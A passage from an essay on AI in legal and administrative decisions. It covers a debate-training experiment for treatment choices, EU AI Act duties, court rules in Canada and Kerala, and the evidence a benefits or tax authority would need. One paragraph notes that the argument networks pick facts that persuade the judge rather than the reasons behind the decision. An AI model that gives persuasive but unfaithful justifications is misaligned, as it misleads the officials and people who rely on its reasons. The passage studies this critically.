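In the same experiment, the judge picked the right treatment 65% of the time when shown six facts chosen at random. When a trained network chose the facts to support the right treatment, accuracy rose to nearly 90%. An opponent was then allowed to choose three of the six. Accuracy fell to 38%, worse than guessing, if the first network had learned to argue without opposition, but stayed at about 85% if it had learned by debating. Lawyers will recognise this problem, because a case that sounds convincing from one side can fail once the other side responds.

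But no human judged any of these debates. The researchers trained the judge on the assumption that the doctor's actual treatment was always better justified than a randomly chosen alternative. "Right" therefore meant "what the doctor did", and a mistake that most doctors make would count as justified. The evidence of medical benefit also came from old records. Part of that evidence was that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's, but Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern with random doses.

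The networks that produce the arguments are separate from the policy that chooses the treatment, and they search for facts that will persuade the judge, which may not be the facts that led to the choice. In law, an official who refuses a claim for one reason and defends the refusal with another has not met her duty to give reasons. The experiment shows that training can favour decisions that are easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the defence gives the actual reasons for the decision.

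### European law and court policies

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. According to its recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. Systems that decide whether people qualify for public benefits are. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, which rules out some possible bail tools.

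Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties don't apply to such systems until December 2027. They may not cover the main case here, because the recitals say that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

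Some courts have set stricter rules for themselves. Canada's Federal Court said in December 2023 that it would not use automated decision-making in its judgments without first consulting the public. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred judges in its district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Under rules like Kerala's, a system could learn only from decisions that judges had made themselves.

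### What the authority would have to show

A public authority could organise its evidence as a safety case, but it has to show both that harm is rare and that each decision was lawful.

| Requirement | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | A legal power to select people this way, and a named official who approved the reward | A reward that only the software team had seen |
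| Permitted factors | Tests for forbidden facts and close substitutes | A postcode that stands in for ethnic origin |
| Reasons | The facts that produced the decision, including any random draw | An explanation that would read the same if the decision had rested on other facts |
| Human decision | Records of officials changing the system's proposals, and time to read each file | Officials who approve everything |
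| Appeal | A reviewer who sees the whole file and can change the result | A reviewer who sees only a risk score |
| Logs | The version, inputs, chance of selection and result for every case | A decision that nobody can reconstruct |
| Correction of past cases | A rehearsed way to find and reopen affected files | An error corrected only for future cases |

Appeals protect individuals, but they make poor training data. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, and 50 people appeal and win. A system that treats refusals as correct unless they are overturned will count the other 950 errors as correct decisions. It may also learn to refuse the kinds of people who seldom appeal, such as those who are ill or can't read the letter. The office should therefore have officers recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. This is exploration too, but it can't leave a claimant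 worse off, because at worst the refusal stands.

Random selection needs its own protection against abuse, since an official could pick an enemy and claim the choice was random. The authority can prevent this by fixing the list of taxpayers and the method of the draw beforehand, then letting an outside auditor repeat the draw and check that it produces the same names.

Correcting past cases is the requirement that learning makes hardest to meet. Suppose the office discovers in June that version 7 of its system treated a change of address as a sign of fraud. Version 7 has handled 20,000 claims since January. If the logs are complete, the office can run those claims again without that factor and find, say, 600 that would have come out differently. Officers then have to reopen all 600 and pay what the office owes. They also have to check version 8, because it learned from version 7's decisions.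 Some claimants will have given up after the first refusal, so the office has to contact them rather than wait for appeals.
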